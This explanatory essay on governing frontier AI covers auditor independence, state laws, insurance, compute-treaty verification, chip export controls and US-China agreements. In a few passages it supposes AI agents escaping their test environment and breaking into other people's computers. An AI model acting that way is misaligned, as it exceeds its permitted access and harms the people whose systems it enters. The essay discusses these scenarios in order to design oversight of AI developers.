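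The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that the audit is also limited in scope, since the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer with a vague framework, like the bare-bones one xAI published for California, could pass easily. The Center defends the limited scope because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, and it expects the law to help create the expertise that stricter audits would need.

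The penalty for violating the Illinois law is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

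Anthropic has voluntarily given some outsiders more freedom than Illinois requires. In October 2026 it admitted six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified. Most outside evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that conducts narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

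Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an audit fee if it angered Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would fund their own work.

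In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with the evaluators it had promised to admit. That month it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and one of the dismissed men said former colleagues were now afraid to.

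Even an independent evaluator with full access could miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, thinks the tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Better access and stricter rules on conflicts of interest cannot solve these problems.

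### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. The state already required heavily polluting factories to hire private firms to measure their emissions. The firms' readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

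Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Together with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
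- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditing firms under both systems, so incompetent firms alone do not explain the false reports under the old system.

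Emissions from factories under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Factories had reason to respond because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it suggests a weakness in the laws of California and Illinois. Both forbid a developer to pay more for a favourable audit, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. Auditors therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

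Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two evaluators may get different results from the same AI model because they phrase the task differently or give the model different tools.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a larger example of what can happen when clients choose their assessors. A bank that packaged mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate them and could switch to a more generous agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of the problem was honest error, since the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

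Financial regulations increased demand for high ratings by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. A bank could therefore benefit from a top rating even if it doubted the agency's work. The legal presumption in the early version of SB 813 could have created similar demand for certificates for AI models.

### Two industries that policed themselves

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of engineers, some of them borrowed from other plants, to inspect its members' reactors and grade them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why this worked. The companies believed that another serious accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so each had a stake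 in how the others ran theirs.

Because shared risk alone would not have forced a careless company to improve, the Institute's head presented the grades to the companies' assembled chief executives, who could see which of their colleagues were endangering the rest. The industry's mutual insurer required companies to belong to the Institute and charged less for plants with good grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could close a reactor, backed up both the Institute and the insurer.

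The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the Institute relied on the federal Commission's power to shut plants down. The Institute's inspectors understood the plant's problems well and had criticised it for years, but the company did not act on their advice until the Commission closed the plant in 1987. The Commission gave the order after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute then blamed the company's leaders in a blunt report, and the top executives soon left.

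Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, with codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its first years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that broke them.

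Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared toxic emissions from members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly. This could partly reflect who joined, because companies that polluted more for their type of business were more likely to be members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Membership may have given companies a good reputation without the expense of reducing their pollution.

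AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in that there are few of them and a disaster caused by one could lead to harsh laws for all. But most American nuclear companies sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor, while frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in those years, but no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs it.

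### What an insurer can price

Insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a company's safety. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an incident that causes $500 million in damage, for which courts would hold it liable. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the insurer adds 20% for expenses and profit, the annual premium is $12 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce the premium to $6 million, so installing it saves the developer money if it costs less than $6 million a year.

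The insurer has to know whether the safeguard works, so it has a reason to hire good auditors. Insurance also depends on victims being able to win in court. If they cannot show that the model caused their loss, the developer has little liability to insure.

This method fails for very large losses. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would refuse to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save everyone else far more than that. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

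A law could require the developer to carry more insurance than the company is worth. With $100 billion of cover, the premium would be about $100 million before the insurer's expenses, which is closer to the true cost of the risk but still too little to justify the safeguard. Insurers' capital limits how much more cover the government could require. Insurers also usually rely on most of their customers not having accidents at once, but a widely used model could harm thousands of insured businesses on the same day.

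American nuclear law makes competitors share some of the cost of an accident. Each reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives every owner a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant. A similar pool for AI would have fewer contributors, and their payments would also be capped, so the public would still bear much of the cost of the largest disasters.

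The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI agent causes harm that could have been far worse, courts could add damages for the larger risk. If an agent caused $10 million in damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $1 billion. Developers would then pay for the risk before a disaster too large for them to cover. But a court has no reliable way to tell whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, which would reduce the extra damages to $100 million.

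Insurers face the same uncertainty. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years without a disaster. Even if each had a 3% risk every year, there would be a 5% chance of this record (0.97¹⁰⁰). A fair annual premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to $30 million. Car insurers can narrow the range using data on millions of drivers and accidents, but new AI models can differ so much from older ones that even a long record might be a poor guide. Insurance is better suited to frequent, limited incidents such as data leaks and small break-ins.

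### A worked arrangement for one developer

Consider again the company with a turnover of $20 billion that could gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard, in this case one that keeps its AI agents inside their test environment. A government could combine the remedies like this:

| Task | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the rule | Legislature and a national agency | They require developers to keep agents out of other people's systems, and the agency updates the tests |
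| Checks | Licensed auditor | The agency chooses it by lot and pays it from a levy on all developers. Its staff work inside the company, and government engineers repeat some tests |
| Punishes | Agency, with appeal to a court | It fines the developer, halts a dangerous model or withdraws the auditor's licence. An insurer raises the premium after a bad audit |

If the auditor detects a missing safeguard 60% of the time and wrongly accuses a careful developer 10% of the time, then by the formula from the herder game, the fine F must satisfy F × (0.6 − 0.1) > $50 million, so F must exceed $100 million. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would be more than enough, but Illinois's maximum would be far too small.

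The auditor also needs an incentive to be careful. Suppose a careful audit costs it $4 million more than a careless one, and the government's repeated tests have a 20% chance of exposing carelessness. If exposure would lose the auditor a licence worth $30 million in future profits, carelessness costs it $6 million on average, so it does the work properly. Now suppose the developer chooses the auditor, and an honest report would lose the auditor a renewal worth $3 million. Careful, honest work then costs it $7 million, and it does better by being careless, even though the government still repeats the tests.

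The arrangement could fail if there are too few qualified auditors. An agency with only three to choose from might hesitate to ban one. If auditors believe there is only a 50% chance that it would do so, the expected penalty for carelessness falls from $6 million to $3 million, which is less than the $4 million they save.

The tests might also be poor. Repeating a bad test can expose an auditor that lied about the result, but an honest auditor and a government engineer may both miss the same danger. If the auditor detected only 15% of missing safeguards and made false accusations 10% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. The agency would also punish careful developers almost as often as careless ones.

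No fine would deter a developer that expected a permanent lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The agency would have to stop the model instead, and the auditor's staff would have to warn the agency in time. The staff would need to watch training as it happens, because an annual report could arrive months after the agents had escaped. The agency would also have to be willing to act on a warning before anyone had been hurt.

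Finally, the agency can fine or halt only developers in its jurisdiction. A foreign rival could skip the safeguard and release its model sooner, which would pressure the government to ease the tests.

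## AI between states: treaties, chip controls and deterrence

The United States could stop every careless developer within its borders and still be in a race with China, because its rules bind only its own companies. A country that makes its developers wait falls behind its rival, but both countries benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe. For this reason, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider national standards a promising way to govern how people use AI but a weaker way to govern its development.

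### Is there a race?

American politicians often talk as if the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

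Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing, at least towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In public, its government does not obviously talk or act as if it wants to get there first. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to win. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have an interest in it.

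China could be doing more in secret than it admits, and countries can race without a declared goal. Chinese and American companies already gain by releasing better models sooner, so they are racing commercially whatever their governments intend. How China would respond to American restraint is less clear. If it would hold back too, the two countries are in an assurance game, and American talk of winning could start the race that American politicians say is already under way. If China would press on regardless, an agreement would need penalties.

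Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because AI is dangerous. He reasoned that a country with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States succeeded. It also assumes that American leaders would use their lead to improve safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest.

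### An inspectorate, a joint project or a limit on training

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would inspect developers and check that they met common safety standards. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has supported a similar idea.

Others want countries to build the most powerful AI together and forbid it everywhere else, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for nuclear materials. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system that supervised every country's research, though countries would give up some sovereignty. Inspectors would only have to find forbidden projects, not judge whether each permitted one was safe. A shared laboratory without the ban would be easier to agree on, but it might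 simply add another competitor.

A third option is a treaty that bans training models above a certain size, or allows it only under supervision. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers have also never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller countries, so the treaty would need a verification method they could tolerate.

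### How inspectors could count compute

Developers need algorithms, data and compute (the computing power used to train and run a model). Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but compute depends on physical chips that only a few companies can make.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days. Inspectors could look for such a run as follows:

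1. Chipmakers report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip.
2. Owners declare where each chip is, and inspectors visit data centres to check.
3. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Developers keep records that explain the snapshots.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare their snapshots with the records.

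Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the chance that they find none of the misused chips is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Using only 2,900 chips would reduce the country's risk of detection from 95% to 25%, but the run would then take 1,000 days. Inspectors could raise the risk back to 95% by checking 1,000 chips.

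A random sample of declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. If owners write off 3% of a million chips as broken or lost, the missing 30,000 are enough for the forbidden run. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when a large plant's measurement error exceeds the amount of material needed for a bomb. Owners would therefore have to hand in broken chips or prove they had destroyed them.

Inspections could also expose secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon, unlike a bomb, loses most of its value once a rival knows what it is. A full list of data centres would also show an enemy where to strike, the same fear that made Soviet officials wary of inspections in 1946. The snapshots might be easier to accept if a machine compared them with the records and reported to inspectors only whether they matched, but both sides would have to trust the machine.

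### What would escape as training becomes more efficient

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table applies this rate to the 100-day run, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Years after the treaty | Chips needed | Power needed |
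|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 6 | 57 | 0.08 megawatts |

Inspectors could hardly overlook a data centre that uses 41 megawatts, but by the fourth year a developer could hide the chips in an ordinary office building. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect universities and many ordinary companies. Progress might slow if the treaty also restricted the large experiments that help researchers find better methods. Still, Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on compute would therefore only delay superintelligence, and its value depends on what researchers learn about safety before the limit stops working.

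Copying a model requires no training. If someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, others can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Sophia Hatz's review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers find it useful to compare controlling chips to controlling uranium, since both are scarce inputs. One of them, Mauricio Baker, argues that AI agreements could be as verifiable as nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a model that anyone can copy.

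AI also has uses throughout the economy, and private companies lead its development, so a ban on large models would cost far more than a ban on nuclear weapons. Governments agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was dangerous, but they have no such consensus about AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord notes that spies gave the Soviet Union key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite the project's heavy security. If AI secrets leak as quickly, a developer that postpones safety work until just before it succeeds will have little time for that work. This is a further problem for Aschenbrenner's plan.

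Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By this reasoning, China is unlikely to accept a treaty that permanently fixes an American lead in AI.

### The danger of a body that could stop everyone

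In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn beneficial white balls and grey ones that do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, and only one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers.

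Bostrom argues that a civilisation could survive such an invention only with extremely effective policing, and that dangers between states would require effective global governance. He acknowledges that the same powers could help a despot, since a government able to stop all 8,000 attackers could also find every dissident.

Kristian Rönn accepts that a black ball is possible but would still rather rely on suppliers and investors than on a world government. His approach works only while a dangerous project needs something scarce. A chipmaker can notice a customer that wants 29,000 chips, but it can hardly investigate everyone who wants 57. As training becomes more efficient, such a project needs fewer chips, and Rönn's reply to Bostrom's argument becomes weaker.

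The danger of tyranny also depends on what the central body can do. An inspectorate that only reports violations has little power to abuse. A body that can halt training could use that power to favour some countries over others, and a joint project with a monopoly would control the world's most capable AI. Rejecting a central body does not remove this danger, because the winner of an unregulated race might hold a similar monopoly. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

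In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that large AI chips should work only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip in the world, which would limit each body's power to halt AI. Any of the bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, but none could stop a rival's chips while leaving its allies' chips running.

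This would make a selective shutdown difficult, but it would also make an unjustified one easier. If each body had a 5% chance per year of refusing to sign without good reason, the chance that at least one would refuse in a given year would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce that risk, but then a single body that recognised a real danger could not stop the chips. Existing chips would not need the signatures, and a country with its own chip factories could make more chips like them.

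### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy that needs no central body. Each country would threaten to disable a rival's AI project if the rival came close to gaining permanent dominance. If every country expects this response, none gains by seeking such dominance.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a country from pursuing a large prize. Suppose a country values dominance at 100 and its data centres at 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, the expected value of trying for dominance is 100(1 − p) − 10p, which is negative only when p is above about 91%. The rival must also notice the attempt in time and be willing to risk retaliation.

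Rendall and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. However, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

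Nuclear deterrence is safest when both sides' weapons can survive an attack, but deterrence by sabotage requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Each country therefore has a reason to bury or disperse its data centres, which would weaken the threat of sabotage and make a compute treaty harder to verify. A country can wait for a nuclear attack before retaliating, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before anyone knew how capable the result would be, so a false alarm could start a war.

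Seth Baum and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They suggest that countries could threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure, which would let rival AI powers coexist. If the threats of sabotage and retaliation were both credible, the threat of retaliation would deter states from carrying out the sabotage.

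### Faster work on defence

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes that people speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters and vaccines against engineered diseases, and software that is harder to break into. Each makes an attack less damaging without anyone having to monitor the attackers. A country can also start alone, since better software protects it whether or not China does the same.

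But many tools are useful for both attack and defence. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 possible toxins within hours. A program that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Strong defences can even provoke an attack. If AI enabled one country to build a reliable missile shield, its rival might fear losing its nuclear deterrent and strike before the shield was ready.

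Research on keeping AI under human control is easier to share, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a powerful system. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A published testing method might therefore spread easily, but help with a rival's most advanced model would be harder to share. Better safety methods could encourage developers to release immature systems sooner, which would offset some of the benefit.

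### Several institutions instead of one

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues oppose a single world agency because they think AI changes too quickly and raises too many different issues for one body to manage. Standards organisations, national safety institutes and groups of allied countries can each work on part of the problem, and if one fails, the others can continue. They cite the internet, whose technical rules come from a loose collection of organisations with limited government involvement.

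One weakness of the comparison with the internet is that an AI developer may gain a lead by ignoring a safety standard. A company that ignores the internet's technical standards cuts itself off from everyone else, so it has a reason to follow them even without the threat of punishment. Overlapping bodies could help with shared tests and definitions, but none could stop a dangerous training run unless a government gave it that power. Kerry and colleagues accept that broad limits on military AI are impossible without an agreement between the United States and China.

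In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they want mandatory testing, outside review and government-to-government reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN to consider a body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that incidents can build some of the consensus that AI has lacked.

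China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. India has joined neither the September call nor the Chinese organisation. Governments that can choose among several bodies may join the one with the fewest obligations, or none at all.

### Chips, minerals and retaliation

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. As with Rönn's governance nodes, a few suppliers can cut off a customer, but here one government orders the cutoff and targets a rival rather than careless developers in general.

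Suppose the restrictions leave Chinese developers with a quarter of the compute that American developers have. If both use the same methods, and the compute needed for a given model halves every eight months, China reaches each level of capability 16 months after the United States. The delay would be shorter if both countries kept adding chips. The United States could use this lead to test its models more carefully or try to extend it.

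On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in other countries' data centres when they could not buy them. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump postponed tougher limits, saying it would be unwise to insult China just before his visit that week.

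China has its own leverage because it dominates the supply of several minerals that electronics makers need. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, and both sides soon suspended their measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

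In this case, mutual threat worked much as it can in the repeated herder game. Each side could see what the other had done and respond within weeks, and both preferred to back down. But their restraint applied to the trade war, and neither side made any promises about how it would develop AI.

Chip controls also give China a reason to replace American suppliers. The most advanced American chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips, though he thought the country was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future treaty will lose its easiest means of control, because inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as records from current suppliers.

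### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Several of the terms they reportedly agreed there are known only from American officials' remarks.

| Term | Source | Left undefined |
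|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | White House fact sheet | What it should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident |
| More cooperation on AI (November) | Chinese government's written account | What kind of cooperation |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November) | Bessent, in a television interview | "Major" and "involvement" |
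| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, speaking to reporters | What they are and when they would apply |

The written terms come from each government's account of the U.S.-China talks, not from a treaty that both signed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

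Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such national law. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, so Chinese officials could hear about an attack from the hospital long before they heard from Washington. A national reporting law would therefore make the international channel more useful, even if China never adopted the same safety standards.

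Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a machine's recommendation within seconds. Still, a clear written promise might influence how each country trains its officers and designs its weapons.

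Trump announced joint guardrails, a change from his usual opposition to regulation, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is compatible with almost any policy.

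Before the meeting, Bessent had been more specific, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would require no inspectors and could make both countries' models safer. But Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. She said Chinese officials can see the American cabinet arguing over chip sales and don't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire.
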